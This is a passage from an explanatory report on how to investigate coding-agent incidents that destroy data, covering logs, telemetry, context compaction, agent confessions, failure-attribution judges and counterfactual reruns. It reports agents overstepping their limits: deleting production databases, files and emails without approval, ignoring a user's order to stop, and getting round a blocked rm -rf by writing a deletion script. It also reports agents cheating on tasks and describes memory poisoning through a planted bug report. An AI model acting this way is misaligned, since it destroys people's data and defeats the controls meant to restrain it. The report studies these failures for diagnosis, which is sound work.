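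The test can't show what the agent would have done if its command had failed. In the Rootly interview, Grigorev recalls a post about someone who had blocked Codex from using `rm -rf`. Codex wrote a Python script that deleted the files instead. The anecdote is second-hand, but it illustrates how an agent can get around a blocked command. Running the PocketOS request with a staging-only token could show that this request would have failed. Whether the data would have survived depends on the agent's next action, and finding that out requires running the model.

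### What the agent had been shown

The state can also affect what the model chooses to do, but only through text that reaches its context. In the invented example, the agent might have run `ls builds` before deleting anything. That command prints the names `data`, `v1` and `v2`, which is accurate but doesn't show that `data` is a link. `ls -l builds` would also have printed an arrow and the path `/srv/customers`, which would have served as a warning. An investigator should therefore find the last tool result that described the relevant part of the state, and check whether it was still in the context and still true when the destructive command ran.

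If nothing in the context revealed the link, the agent couldn't have avoided it on purpose, but the developer's wording could still have affected the outcome. The narrower message names `v1` and `v2`, so it usually keeps the agent away from `data` even if neither the developer nor the agent knows what `data` is. An instruction to inspect each entry first could have brought the warning into the context.

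If the agent had seen that `data` pointed to the customer database, a lack of information would not explain why it ran the command. The investigator would then have to consider the prompt, the model's tendencies or chance as explanations.

A tool result can also be misleading. In another invented variation, a cleanup utility prints "All entries in `builds/` are safe to delete" because it doesn't recognise links. That output is then a candidate cause, and the natural way to measure its influence is to see what the agent does when given an accurate report instead. The developer's message may still have contributed, since the agent might never have run the utility without the request for a cleanup.

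In Grigorev's case, the agent's information was probably incomplete or out of date rather than false. It argued for `terraform destroy` on the grounds that Terraform had created the duplicates, which was true. The command would have been reasonable while the state file listed only those duplicates. The agent had unpacked the archive itself, so its context should have contained at least the command that replaced the state file, unless something had since removed that command from the context. Grigorev had less warning, because he hadn't noticed the replacement.

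In the junction case, the model may never have received the misleading information. If the script checked whether each folder was a symbolic link, the check would have reported that a junction was not one, and the script would have continued without returning to the agent for a decision. The agent could have learned about the junctions only by inspecting the folders before it ran the script.

In the PocketOS case, it is still unclear whether a tool result had wrongly labelled the volume as part of staging or the agent acted without checking. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane's post includes the final request, but not the earlier tool results or the point at which the agent obtained the volume's ID.

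## What the logs record and what they leave out

In the PocketOS case, the tool results are missing, so it is unclear whether one of them misled the agent about the volume or the model guessed carelessly. Other gaps in a log leave other explanations open, and coding agents can leave several of these gaps by default.

### The evidence a causal claim needs

To support the claim that a particular prompt caused a deletion, a log has to contain the following:

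| Evidence | Rival explanation that stays open without it |
|---|---|
| The exact context at each step | Another text led to the command, or the logged prompt never reached the model |
| The versions of the model and the harness | An update or a fault on the provider's side changed the agent's behaviour |
| The sampling settings | The command was a rare draw, and reruns at other settings misjudge how rare |
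| Tool calls, with their arguments and results | A tool misinformed the agent, or a different command did the damage |
| Files, links and permissions before and after the command | An unusual environment made an ordinary command destructive |
| The credentials behind each request | Another program or person deleted the data |

The state of the disk matters both before and after the command. In the invented example, the symbolic link survives `rm -rf builds/*/*`, so a developer who lists the directory afterwards will find it, but only an earlier listing shows that the link was there when the command ran.

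Logging an identifier for the token is enough to record which credential was used, and it is safer than storing the token itself. Railway's API would presumably have accepted the same request from any program that held PocketOS's token, so a record of the deletion alone wouldn't show that the agent sent the request.

### What Claude Code keeps

Claude Code produces two separate records. One is a transcript of each session, which it saves on the user's machine under `~/.claude/projects`. The other is telemetry, a stream of measurements and events that an organisation can send to a server of its choice. Telemetry is off until someone enables it, and even then it leaves out most of the content, as Anthropic's *Monitoring* explains:

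| Content | What telemetry includes by default | What adds the content |
|---|---|---|
| The user's message | Its length | A setting for prompts |
| The model's reply | Its length | The setting for prompts, or one for replies |
| A shell command | The tool's name, whether it succeeded, how long it took and the size of its input | A setting for tool details |
| A tool's result | Its size | Tracing, plus a setting for tool content |
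| The whole request to the model | Token counts | A setting for raw requests and responses |

For the invented incident, the default telemetry would show that the developer typed 70 characters and that a shell command succeeded. The two plausible commands differ by two characters, so the only trace of which one ran might be a two-byte difference in the input size. Prompts and commands can contain passwords and customer data, which is a good reason not to log their content, but without it the logs can't be used to determine what caused a deletion.

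The raw-request setting is the most useful to an investigator because it records what the harness sent, including the whole conversation history, but by default it cuts each request off at about 60 kilobytes. A context of 160,000 tokens is roughly ten times as long, so most of it would be missing. Another setting writes complete requests to files.

The logs have smaller gaps in tool results even with the content settings on. Anthropic notes that a call that ends in an error produces no output event, although the tool details setting records the error message. Rereading an unchanged file produces none either. When the agent writes a script with its file-writing tool, as it may have done in the junction case, the logs include an output event only if the settings for tool content and tool details are both on.

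By default, telemetry includes the model's name but not the version of Claude Code, so for an incident in March or April 2026, an investigator would have to use the date to work out which of Anthropic's changes to the harness applied. Claude Code's labels for the model's name, the response's identifier and the reason the model stopped come from the generative AI conventions in OpenTelemetry, an open standard for telemetry. The documented attributes of a model request don't include temperature or seed.

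These settings cover only what passes between the harness, the model and the tools. Links and permissions on the disk appear in the logs only if a command printed them, so an investigator needs a separate snapshot of the environment.

Access can also depend on the customer's subscription. Anthropic offers telemetry for Cowork, another of its agents, only on Team and Enterprise plans. Only Enterprise customers can retrieve Cowork session transcripts through Anthropic's compliance service.

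### What a prompt identifier shows

Claude Code gives each user message a random identifier, `prompt.id`, and attaches it to every event until the next message. Anthropic's documentation says this ties the events to "the single prompt that triggered them". Filtering by the identifier quickly collects the model requests and tool calls that followed a message. But Claude Code assigns the identifier by timing, regardless of what led the model to act.

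In the hypothetical experiment with 400 runs, every command would carry the identifier of the message that opened its run, whether or not the run ended in a loss. This would be so even if the two wordings had the same deletion rate, instead of 12 losses with the original wording and 2 with the narrower one. The identifier is therefore evidence that the deletion happened while the agent was processing the message, but not that the message made a difference.

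A prompt identifier can also point to the wrong text. Suppose the developer's first message leads the agent to write a plan that includes a deletion, and the developer then types "continue". The deletion carries the identifier of "continue". A deletion caused by a planted instruction in a tool result likewise carries the identifier of whatever the developer last typed.

Claude Code numbers its events, but the numbering restarts with each new process, so a later event in a resumed session can have a lower number than an earlier one. Anthropic advises sorting events by timestamp and using the numbers only to order events with the same timestamp.

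### Instructions that compaction removed

Compaction can make even a complete transcript misleading. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that in agents including Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor, each later compaction works on the previous summary. Once a summary omits an instruction, later summaries can't recover it unless someone repeats it or the harness adds it again.

*TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding-agent workloads, identified compactions from sudden, lasting drops in the size of the model's input. It found at least one compaction in 9.7% of all sessions (18.4% of Codex sessions and 4.5% of Claude sessions). Sessions with compactions averaged 3.7 each.

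How much of the conversation survives compaction depends on the harness. *Harness Engineering* (2026) compares the source code of eleven coding agents. Gemini CLI compacts the history when it exceeds half of the model's limit, and keeps the latest 30% word for word. Hermes keeps the first three messages as well as recent ones, and Mistral Vibe puts earlier user messages back after compacting. An opening instruction such as "never touch the data directory" should therefore survive in Hermes, but in Gemini CLI it would survive only if the summary included it. Hermes also starts a new session instead of rewriting the old transcript, so an investigator can compare the summary with the history it replaced.

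In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, blamed compaction for the loss of her emails. She had connected an agent called OpenClaw to her inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to wait for her approval before acting. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), she wrote that this had worked well on a small test inbox. On her real inbox, the agent began deleting emails in bulk and kept going despite her messages telling it to stop, until she ran to her computer. She wrote that the larger inbox had triggered compaction and that "during the compaction, it lost my original instruction".

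This is plausible, and it accounts for the difference between the two inboxes. But the screenshot published with her post shows the chat and the agent's commands, not the requests that OpenClaw sent to the model, so we can't tell from it whether the summary lacked her instruction. Losing that instruction also wouldn't explain why the agent kept going after she wrote "Stop don't do anything". OpenClaw may not have passed her new messages to the model while it was working, or the model may have received them and carried on. The next request to the model would show which happened.

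*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes an experiment based on the incident. The agent obeyed the instruction to wait for approval at first, but compaction then produced a summary that omitted this instruction and described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. When the user asked the agent to continue, it deleted ten emails without approval. The experiment shows that compaction can lead to this kind of deletion, though not that it did so in Yue's inbox. In telemetry like Claude Code's, those ten deletions would carry the identifier of the message asking the agent to continue.

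Instructions like Yue's appear especially likely to be lost in compaction. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find the user's instructions in 44 real coding sessions that included a compaction, and to check whether the next summary kept them. The summaries kept 81% of the 269 instructions. They dropped only 6.2% of those about what to build, but 36.8% of those about what to leave alone and 35.9% of those about how to work. This is probably because a summary concentrates on what the agent needs to finish the task, and the agent can finish without the prohibitions.

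Estimates of the overall loss vary widely. In one set of tests in *Lost in Context Compaction*, at most 28.6% of such side conditions survived. Salle and colleagues point out that this earlier work mostly used open-weight models with smaller context windows, and simulated compaction by cutting sessions off at 100,000 tokens. In their own experiments, the loss also depended heavily on the model. They gave agents a programming task with three rules against cheating, and told the summarising model to preserve constraints. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 of the three rules, while those by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73.

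Salle and colleagues found that the agents began cheating before the first compaction, so the loss of the rules in compaction can't explain why the cheating started. They suggest that the cheating may instead have led the agents to omit the rules, because an agent that is already breaking a rule has little reason to restate it in a summary. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly warns that a task may fail after compaction even if compaction didn't contribute to the failure.

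Comparing what an agent does with and without compaction, from the same point, provides better evidence. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, did this at 590 compaction points in AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated applications:

1. They restored the applications to their state at the moment of compaction.
2. They let the agent continue for up to five actions, in some runs with the context from just before compaction and in others with the new summary in its place.
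3. They counted the actions that the environment blocked or that repeated an earlier tool call.
4. They subtracted the average count without the new summary from the average count with it.

Over 4,640 continuations, the summary added 10.8 blocked or failed actions per 100 continuations at the first step. It also added about 3 repeated calls per 100 at that step, an effect that grew at the second step and remained positive afterwards.

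Min and colleagues also measured how much the agent's probabilities for its next action differed from those it had with the full history, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The difference was 0.149 when they kept the newest events word for word, 0.233 when they summarised them and 0.289 when they left them out. Compared with keeping the events word for word, summarising them raised the difference 60% as much as leaving them out did.

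The experiments used one model, MiniMax-M3, on non-coding tasks, and counted wasted actions rather than lost data. The agent could also look up most of what a summary omitted. Even so, the summary changed what the agent did next, so compaction is itself a possible cause of a destructive action. To test this, an investigator needs the context from before and after each compaction.

### Hidden reasoning and the provider's records

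Many models write out reasoning before they act, but some services return only a summary of it, or nothing. Claude Code's telemetry event for a reply also excludes the reasoning. Even if the reasoning doesn't accurately explain the model's choice, it matters to the record because reasoning that stays in the context can influence later actions like any other text.

An agent's earlier reasoning can influence its later work. When Salle and colleagues removed earlier reasoning from the history before the model summarised it, GPT-5.4's score on a test of replicating research papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, although Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex showed no such drop. If an agent decided on a deletion in hidden reasoning and carried it out several steps later, an influence score based only on the visible text might attribute the hidden plan's effect to the developer's message.

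Users also can't see what happened on the provider's servers, such as which server handled a request or how busy it was. Claude Code records Anthropic's identifier for each request. If tracing is on and it connects directly to Anthropic, it can also link its own record to one on the server. The link helps Anthropic find the request but doesn't give the user the server's record. When Anthropic's servers misrouted requests in August and September 2025, a user with perfect local logs could have noticed worse replies but not known that a message had gone to the wrong kind of server.

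### Logs lost with the data

A deletion can destroy the evidence of what caused it. Claude Code stores its transcripts in the user's home directory, so a command such as `rm -rf ~/` deletes them too unless something interrupts it. In the junction case, the project's Git history was lost, but TechRadar reports that the index survived. Git could therefore still list thousands of filenames, which helps show what the project contained.

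Sending telemetry to another machine protects most of it from the deletion. By default, Claude Code sends events every five seconds, so the last few may be missing if the deletion also stops the program. An empty log is not evidence that the agent did nothing, because records can also be missing for reasons unrelated to the deletion. Anthropic says that the settings file in a code repository can switch off a type of telemetry unless an administrator's settings prevent it, and that the export stops if the script that supplies login details for the telemetry server fails.

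### When a stored note looks like a fault in the model

Sometimes the missing evidence is in a different session. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, survey research on agents that save notes, skills and rules for later use. They argue that investigators who look only at the original event or the final behaviour can miss what changed in between, such as an observation that became a standing instruction.

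In an invented variation on the example, an agent reads a bug report three weeks before the loss. An attacker has written in the report that the build folders are disposable and that the right way to clean them is `rm -rf builds/*/*`. The agent saves this advice in its memory file, which the harness loads at the start of every later session. With the advice in the context, the developer's original message leads to a loss in 60% of runs instead of 6%.

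Suppose the team's log contains only the user's messages and the agent's commands. The team sees an ordinary request followed by a destructive command, and reruns the request on a clean machine without the memory file. The data are lost in 6% of runs, so the team concludes that the model occasionally makes this mistake and that they were unlucky.

With the exact context, the team would have seen the note and could have compared runs with and without it. The lower bound on the probability of necessity for the note would have been (0.60 − 0.06) / 0.60, or 0.9. To find out where the note came from, they would also have needed the history of the memory file and the trace of the earlier session, including the bug report that the agent read.

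The note may be malicious, or an agent may have saved it in good faith when `builds/` contained only build folders, before anyone added the link to the customer data. Either way, if the team blames the model and replaces it but keeps the memory file, the new model will start its first session with the same note in its context.

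## Explanations by the agent and by outside judges

When a log doesn't make clear why an agent deleted data, people usually ask the agent to explain, or have a person or another model read the trace and name the step where the run went wrong. These explanations tend to sound more definite than the log, although they are based on much the same text.

### What two agents wrote afterwards

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted PocketOS's production volume, and he published its reply. In *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, Jacobs quotes the agent's admission that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, followed by "I didn't verify." The agent also said that it hadn't read Railway's documentation or checked whether the environments shared the volume's ID, and that nobody had asked for the destructive command.

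A trace could confirm most of the agent's apology, since it would show whether the agent looked up the ID, opened the documentation or was asked to delete anything. It couldn't confirm that the agent guessed, because guessing doesn't appear in a trace as a tool call, and an agent misled by a tool result could have written the same apology.

Claude gave William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, two explanations for deleting his files. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, Baude had asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes and gone to lunch. He returned to a note from Claude saying it had deleted his current syllabus and a set of class notes "by accident". It had not restored them, and it asked whether he could do so from Dropbox, where he later recovered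 them. When Baude replied, "WTF!!!!", Claude told him that he was right to be angry and that it had deleted the files "through my own carelessness".

The facts of the deletion were the same in both messages, but Baude had become angry by the time of the apology. An accident can also be careless, so the two explanations don't contradict each other. Neither shows which command removed the files or what led Claude to issue it. The note was more useful than the apology because it listed what was missing, and Baude could check the list against his folders.

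### How such an account arises

A model answers "Why did you do that?" by the same process it uses to choose a tool call. By then the context contains the command, signs of the damage and an accusation. The model is likely to continue with an apology for a recognisable mistake, regardless of what caused it to issue the command.

The model explains the deletion using the text of the run and the internal activity it computes from that text. It has no separate memory of making the choice. If compaction has since replaced that text with a summary, the explanation is based on the summary.

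In the invented example, suppose the developer asks why the agent ran `rm -rf builds/*/*`, and it replies, "I assumed everything under `builds/` was disposable and didn't check for links." This could be true, and checking might well have saved the data. But if the agent also skips the check in the 94% of runs where the data survive, the missing check can't explain why this run ended differently. This run differed because the agent randomly drew one of two possible commands rather than the other, and the transcript doesn't show how probable each was.

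The wording of the question also affects the agent's explanation. "Why did you do that?" implies that the agent was at fault, and the agent replies by describing a fault. If the developer had asked, "Was my request too vague?", the same model might have said yes. Neither reply is based on comparing the original request with a narrower one, so neither is evidence that the request's wording made a loss more likely.

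### Reasoning written before the command

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. That reasoning is a better candidate for explaining the action than anything the model writes later, such as a confession after a deletion, because it was in the context when the model chose the command and could have affected the choice.

An agent's earlier reasoning can still omit what influenced its action. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. By analogy,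 a line in a project file could lead an agent to run a destructive command without appearing in the agent's reasoning, so its absence there wouldn't rule it out as a cause.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic examined whether models can report their own internal states. He added the pattern that represents a concept to a model's internal activity, then asked the model whether it noticed anything. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials when the pattern was added at the strength that worked best.

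In another test, which is closer to a confession, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also added the concept of bread to the model's internal activity before that word, the model more often said it had meant to write the word, and sometimes invented a reason. A model's account of its own output can therefore draw on more than the visible text, but it can also be confidently wrong. All these models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

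Models also treat a statement differently when it appears to be their own. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a 2026 experiment in which researchers took wrong claims from a model's reasoning about mathematics and logic and moved them, word for word, into messages that appeared to come from a user, a tool or stored memory. The model then explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often. So a model that goes along with its own mistake during a run may readily condemn the same mistake when someone else points it out.

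### Testing a confession

An agent's account is still an easy way to get hypotheses. Based on the PocketOS reply, an investigator could find the tool result that gave the agent the volume's ID and check whether it named an environment. If the trace survives, the investigator could then edit that result to clearly label the volume as production, rerun the agent from that point, and see whether it still sends the request.

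There is also a simple way to find out whether a confession contains anything that only the acting model could supply:

1. Give the same transcript and the same question to a model that took no part in the run. Keep the labels, so that the agent's actions appear as the new model's own.
2. Collect several replies from each model, because a single reply is one random draw.
3. Compare the specific claims and ignore the tone. Most models apologise in similar words.
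4. Repeat the test with a transcript in which another program deletes the data, and see whether the acting model still confesses.

If the uninvolved model also writes that it guessed and failed to verify, the original confession could have come from the transcript alone. The confession could still be true, but it would add no evidence beyond the transcript. A confession to something that another program did would be worse, because it would show that an accusation alone can produce a confession.

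If only the acting model mentions a detail, such as a particular file that made it think the volume was disposable, that detail is worth testing separately because it may reflect the model's internal activity or only how it tends to write.

### Outside judges

Researchers use the term "failure attribution" for the outside judge's task. Who&When, the benchmark that established the task's usual form in 2025, gives a judge the trace of a failed run by several cooperating agents. The judge must name the agent that made the decisive error and the step where it occurred. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition, in which a step is a decisive error if replacing its action with a correct one would turn the failure into a success. The right answer is the earliest such step.

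In 2025, the best method identified the right step in about 14% of the Who&When traces. For comparison, Jin and colleagues found that choosing a step at random is right 16% of the time on the shorter traces, which have at most ten steps.

*Who&When* relies on people's opinions about which step was decisive. *Who&When Pro*, a much larger benchmark from 2026, avoids this by creating the errors. Its makers built 12,326 failed traces by replaying successful runs exactly up to some step and injecting a failure there, so they know where each run went wrong.

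The table gives recent results as the percentage of traces in which each method named the right step. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, read the trace either all at once or one step at a time. SOAP and ReCast, both from October 2026, examine the internal activity of an open model as it reads the trace.

| Method | Who&When, shorter traces | Who&When, longer traces | Who&When Pro, text only |
|---|---|---|---|
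| Random step | 16% | 6% | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, whole trace | 27% | 18% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, step by step | 32% | 19% | 64% |
| SOAP | 48% | 34% | Not tested |
| ReCast | 45% | 33% | 91% |

The figures for SOAP come from a different selection of traces, so its small lead over ReCast means little. Better models have helped, but not reliably. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) reports no consistent gain from model size on Who&When, and the commercial models it tested did only modestly better than much smaller open models on the longer traces.

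These benchmarks can't be used to answer the question about the developer's prompt, however well a judge scores. Jin and colleagues consider only the model's actions as candidates, and in Who&When the judge likewise has to name an agent and a step. In the invented example, a judge could pick the step that issued `rm -rf builds/*/*` or an earlier step that planned it. It couldn't answer that the request was too broad, that the link was the problem or that the run was unlucky.

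### Why later steps attract blame

An early mistake changes what the agent reads from then on, so the visible problems come later. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, call this downstream contamination. In one of their examples, a wrong click at step 12 took a browser to an irrelevant page, and the agent spent the following steps on failed attempts to recover, each of which looks worse than the click.

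When an agent deletes data, the deletion command is the most visible step, while the earlier step where the agent misread a directory listing or wrote a bad plan may look harmless.

SOAP, the method that Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues developed, tries to send some of the blame back:

1. An open model reads the trace, and SOAP records the model's internal representation of each step.
2. SOAP compares these representations with patterns that it has found in other failed runs. A step that matches a chosen range of these patterns poorly gets a high error score.
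3. SOAP measures how much attention the model pays to each earlier step while it processes a later one. It then adds part of the later steps' error scores to the earlier steps that received the most attention.

The final score of step i is S_i + γB_i, where S_i is the step's own error score, B_i is the average score of the later steps, weighted by their attention to step i, and γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much blame moves back to earlier steps. On the shorter Who&When traces, adding γB_i raised accuracy from 39% to 48%. Choosing the earliest of the five highest-scoring steps gave 21%, so a general preference for early steps doesn't explain the gain. On another benchmark, though, adding γB_i raised accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

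SOAP builds its patterns without step labels, although Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used some labelled traces to choose its settings. Attention is also only a rough guide to dependence. It shows which text the reading model drew on, but a different model may have produced the trace.

Reading one step at a time may also make a judge less likely to blame a step that came too late, because the judge can stop before it sees the consequences. On Who&When Pro, it raised GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy from 33% to 64%. But the injected steps may be easy to recognise.

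### High scores without diagnosis

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that a program can identify many injected errors in Who&When Pro without comparing steps. They trained a simple word-based classifier that scored each step's reasoning separately. It found the faulty step in 95% to 100% of runs by the two agent systems that record their reasoning.

In one of these systems, ALFAgent, which plays text games, the reasoning also stops right after the injected error. A rule that picks the last step with reasoning therefore finds the error 99.7% of the time. Language models that Xu and Gao trained on ALFAgent's labels scored at least 99.7%. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the steps after the error, the trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, scored about 58% before the change and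 lost at most 9 points.

This is a reason to be cautious about ReCast's 91%. ReCast compares the internal representation of each step with the average for successful runs, and a small trained network ranks the steps. For Who&When Pro, Jin and colleagues trained that network on other traces from the same benchmark, so it could have learned to recognize the marks that injection leaves. Xu and Gao didn't test ReCast, and its lower scores on Who&When could also reflect harder traces or doubtful labels. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out Who&When Pro's single-agent traces because scores on them are close to the maximum.

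An accidental deletion is a natural failure, and methods that do well on injected errors may do badly on natural ones. Xu and Gao also examined AFTraj, a benchmark with both kinds. A classifier given only the words of the current step had the same overall score as GPT-4.1, but it found 66% of the injected errors and 20% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% and 55%.

Judges also depend heavily on the agent's stated reasoning. When Xu and Gao removed the reasoning from the ALFAgent traces, the accuracy of the three untrained judges fell by 42 to 46 points. A judge who relies on an agent's reasoning is likely to miss any influence that the reasoning omits.

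### Causes that a transcript doesn't distinguish

Some causes never appear in a transcript. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, studied what happens to a command after the model outputs it and before a program runs it. The harness, the shell and the operating system each process the text and can change it. On some Windows setups, for example, `console.log("test")` reaches the program as `console.log(test)`. The transcript still shows the correct command, followed by a puzzling result.

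Yang and colleagues examined 47,828 shell commands from Claude Code and Codex sessions at one company. Claude Code's Bash tool altered 12% of its commands that contained code, escape sequences or long text. Judges who worked from the transcripts blamed the model for 95.1% of the failures, although the path from the model to the program had caused more than half. They also offer a product that repairs such commands, so an independent check would be welcome. Still, even a careful reading of a transcript would not reveal a change made after the harness recorded the command.

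Other causes appear in the transcript but look just like things that merely accompany a failure. In Pakhomov and Nijkamp's study of planted instructions, for instance, service responses carried the instructions in about 85% of the successful attacks, but also in about 85% of the tasks overall.

Reading the successful attacks more accurately wouldn't have solved this, because even a perfect reader would have found the same share. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also couldn't fix it by counting only the runs in which the agent had encountered the planted instruction. They could locate the first encounter in 97% of the service cases but only 69% of the others, so the two groups weren't comparable.

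Reading successful runs as well as failed ones helps, but it still may not show whether the prompt's wording contributed to the failures. In the invented example, a judge might write "the request was too broad" about all 12 runs that lost the data under the original wording. A consistent judge would write the same about the 188 harmless runs with that wording. The wording still matters, because the narrower message lowers the deletion rate from 6% to 1%. That evidence comes from the runs with the narrower wording, which a judge who reads only the incident hasn't seen.

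### Checking judges against reruns

One reply is that a judge doesn't need to run an experiment for every incident. A doctor can diagnose from an X-ray because others have compared many X-rays with what surgeons found. Pakhomov and Nijkamp accept a version of this argument. They would allow a claim about one run to rest on a method that researchers have validated on representative cases, provided that the right answers came from actual interventions and the method's error rates are public.

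In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison with coding agents. They restarted an agent from many points in 47 failed runs and measured how its chance of success changed from step to step. They also asked four OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, to name the first mistake in each run.

Only 7 of the judges' 188 answers named the step with the largest drop in the chance of success. Another 67 named an earlier step and 88 a later one. At 66% of the steps the judges named, the measured chance of success didn't fall at all. The judges favoured visible actions such as file edits, which made up 31% of the steps they named but only 6% of the steps with the largest drop. The largest drop usually came while the agent was reading something, often just as it adopted a wrong diagnosis.

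Agreement between judges was a poor guide to accuracy. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra gave the same answer for 52 of 57 runs, including ten successful ones, but the two models are closely related. They also reported a mistake in eight of the ten successful runs. Shen and colleagues treat those reports as false alarms, but they didn't restart the successful runs, so some of the reported steps may have been real mistakes from which the agent recovered.

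A human annotator with a software background did somewhat better, but the chance of success didn't fall at five of the ten steps tested from their answers.

The comparison is unfair to the judges in some respects. Shen and colleagues used as few as 16 restarts on each side of a step. With that few restarts and a success rate near 50%, a real drop of ten percentage points would fail to show up about a third of the time. In simulations, their full procedure identified the exact step with the largest drop in only 28% of cases. In 30 of the 47 runs, the agent's chance of success fell gradually, so no single step was clearly decisive.

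Other evidence also suggests that many failures lack a decisive step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examined 257 failures in simulated customer-service tasks and found that 39 had a point after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. In many of the others, the agent had left something undone.

Researchers can score a judge on whether its advice works. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) let a judge replace one action in a failed run and had the original agent continue. They compared the success rate with that of continuations from the agent's own action at the same step. On 62 failures in a simulated online shop, the best of 13 judge models raised the success rate by 51 percentage points. When a strong model had to make its change at the last step, its score fell by 17 points.

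An effective repair is better evidence of a judge's understanding than agreement with a label, though Canale and Soulis point out that such a repair need not be at the earliest cause. Their judges also changed the agent's actions but never the user's request. To validate a judge for disputes about prompts, researchers would need traces of deletions where reruns had already established how much the prompt's wording mattered, including some where it made no difference.

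## Rerunning the incident with one thing changed

In a counterfactual rerun, an investigator restores a coding agent to a point before the deletion, changes one factor and lets the agent continue. Because the agent's choices are partly random, the investigator needs many runs with the change and many without it to compare how often the agent deletes the data. This is the strongest available test of a prompt's role, because the investigator counts what agents do in both situations instead of guessing from one transcript.

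In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) ran a comparison of this kind with Claude Code and Codex. They built 40 small Python projects with out-of-date instruction files. For example, a file might ask for progress messages with `print` when all the existing code used a logging library. The agents had to add a feature to each project. In half of the 320 runs, the user's own instruction file contained a sentence telling the agent to follow the existing code wherever documentation and code disagreed, and to report each inconsistency.

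Without that sentence, Codex rewrote working code to match the outdated file in 20 of 80 runs. These rewrites removed a median of 198 lines, and the project's original tests failed after 17 of them. With the sentence, Codex rewrote no existing code in 80 runs. Claude Code rewrote no existing code in either condition, but without the sentence, the code it added usually followed the outdated file.

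This is good evidence that the sentence prevented the rewrites. The evidence that the outdated file caused them is less direct, because every run included that file. Xu and Wu would have needed a third group of runs with a corrected version of the file to test its effect.

Their runs also started at the beginning of a task, in a fresh copy of a project. A deletion may come hours into a session, so an investigator has to resume the agent partway through a run.

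### Changing one step and running forward

Causal Agent Replay, the program that Shah presented in June 2026, works like this:

1. It restores the context s_k at step k. The steps before k keep their recorded actions.
2. It makes one change at step k.
3. It lets the agent continue to the end many times. The model makes every later choice afresh.
4. It scores each run and compares the share of bad outcomes with the original result, with a confidence interval.

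There are five possible changes. In the invented example, an investigator could use them as follows:

| Change at step k | In the invented example |
|---|---|
| Redraw the action | Ask the model again at the step where it issued `rm -rf builds/*/*` |
| Force an action | Run `rm -rf builds/*` instead |
| Change a tool result | Replace the output of `ls builds` with that of `ls -l builds`, which reveals the link |
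| Edit the history | Replace the developer's message with the narrower one |
| Swap the model | Let a different model take over from this step |

Testing the prompt requires editing the history. If the edit is to the developer's message, step k should be the agent's first action after it, so that the new wording can affect the agent's plans as well as its final command.

Redrawing the action with the original wording changes only the random draw, but the investigator needs it as a baseline. The incident itself is a poor baseline because it is being investigated only because the data were lost. Comparing that one loss with reruns of the narrower wording would make the loss rate appear to fall from 100% to 1%. But reruns with the original wording lose the data only 6% of the time, so 94 of those 99 percentage points come from redrawing the action and 5 come from the wording.

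An investigator can also rerun a single step instead of the rest of the session. The documentation for a Dreadnode agent-testing tool distinguishes between resending the same request to the model with no tools running and resuming a session from a chosen turn with tools running. Resending the request uses far fewer resources and shows how often the model would issue the destructive command. It doesn't show what the command would do, or what the agent would try next if the command failed.

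*Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) gives another reason to examine one decision at a time. In a full rerun, later steps may differ for reasons unrelated to the change under test. The paper's method keeps the earlier steps fixed, edits only the context at one decision and compares the model's responses. This removes much of the noise but misses any influence the prompt had through earlier decisions. For a claim about the developer's message, a full rerun is usually better despite the extra noise.

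### The step that settled the outcome

Redrawing an early step also redraws everything after it, which can make an irrelevant step look important. Take the invented variation in which the agent inspects the directory in 40% of runs and never harms the data in those runs. In the other 60%, it issues the destructive command one time in ten. Suppose that in the actual run the agent read a README file, went ahead without inspecting the directory, issued the command and wrote a closing message. Redrawing each step in turn would give these results:

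| Step redrawn | Runs that lose the data |
|---|---|
| Reading the README file | 6% |
| Going ahead without inspecting `builds/` | 6% |
| Issuing `rm -rf builds/*/*` | 10% |
| Writing the closing message | 100% |

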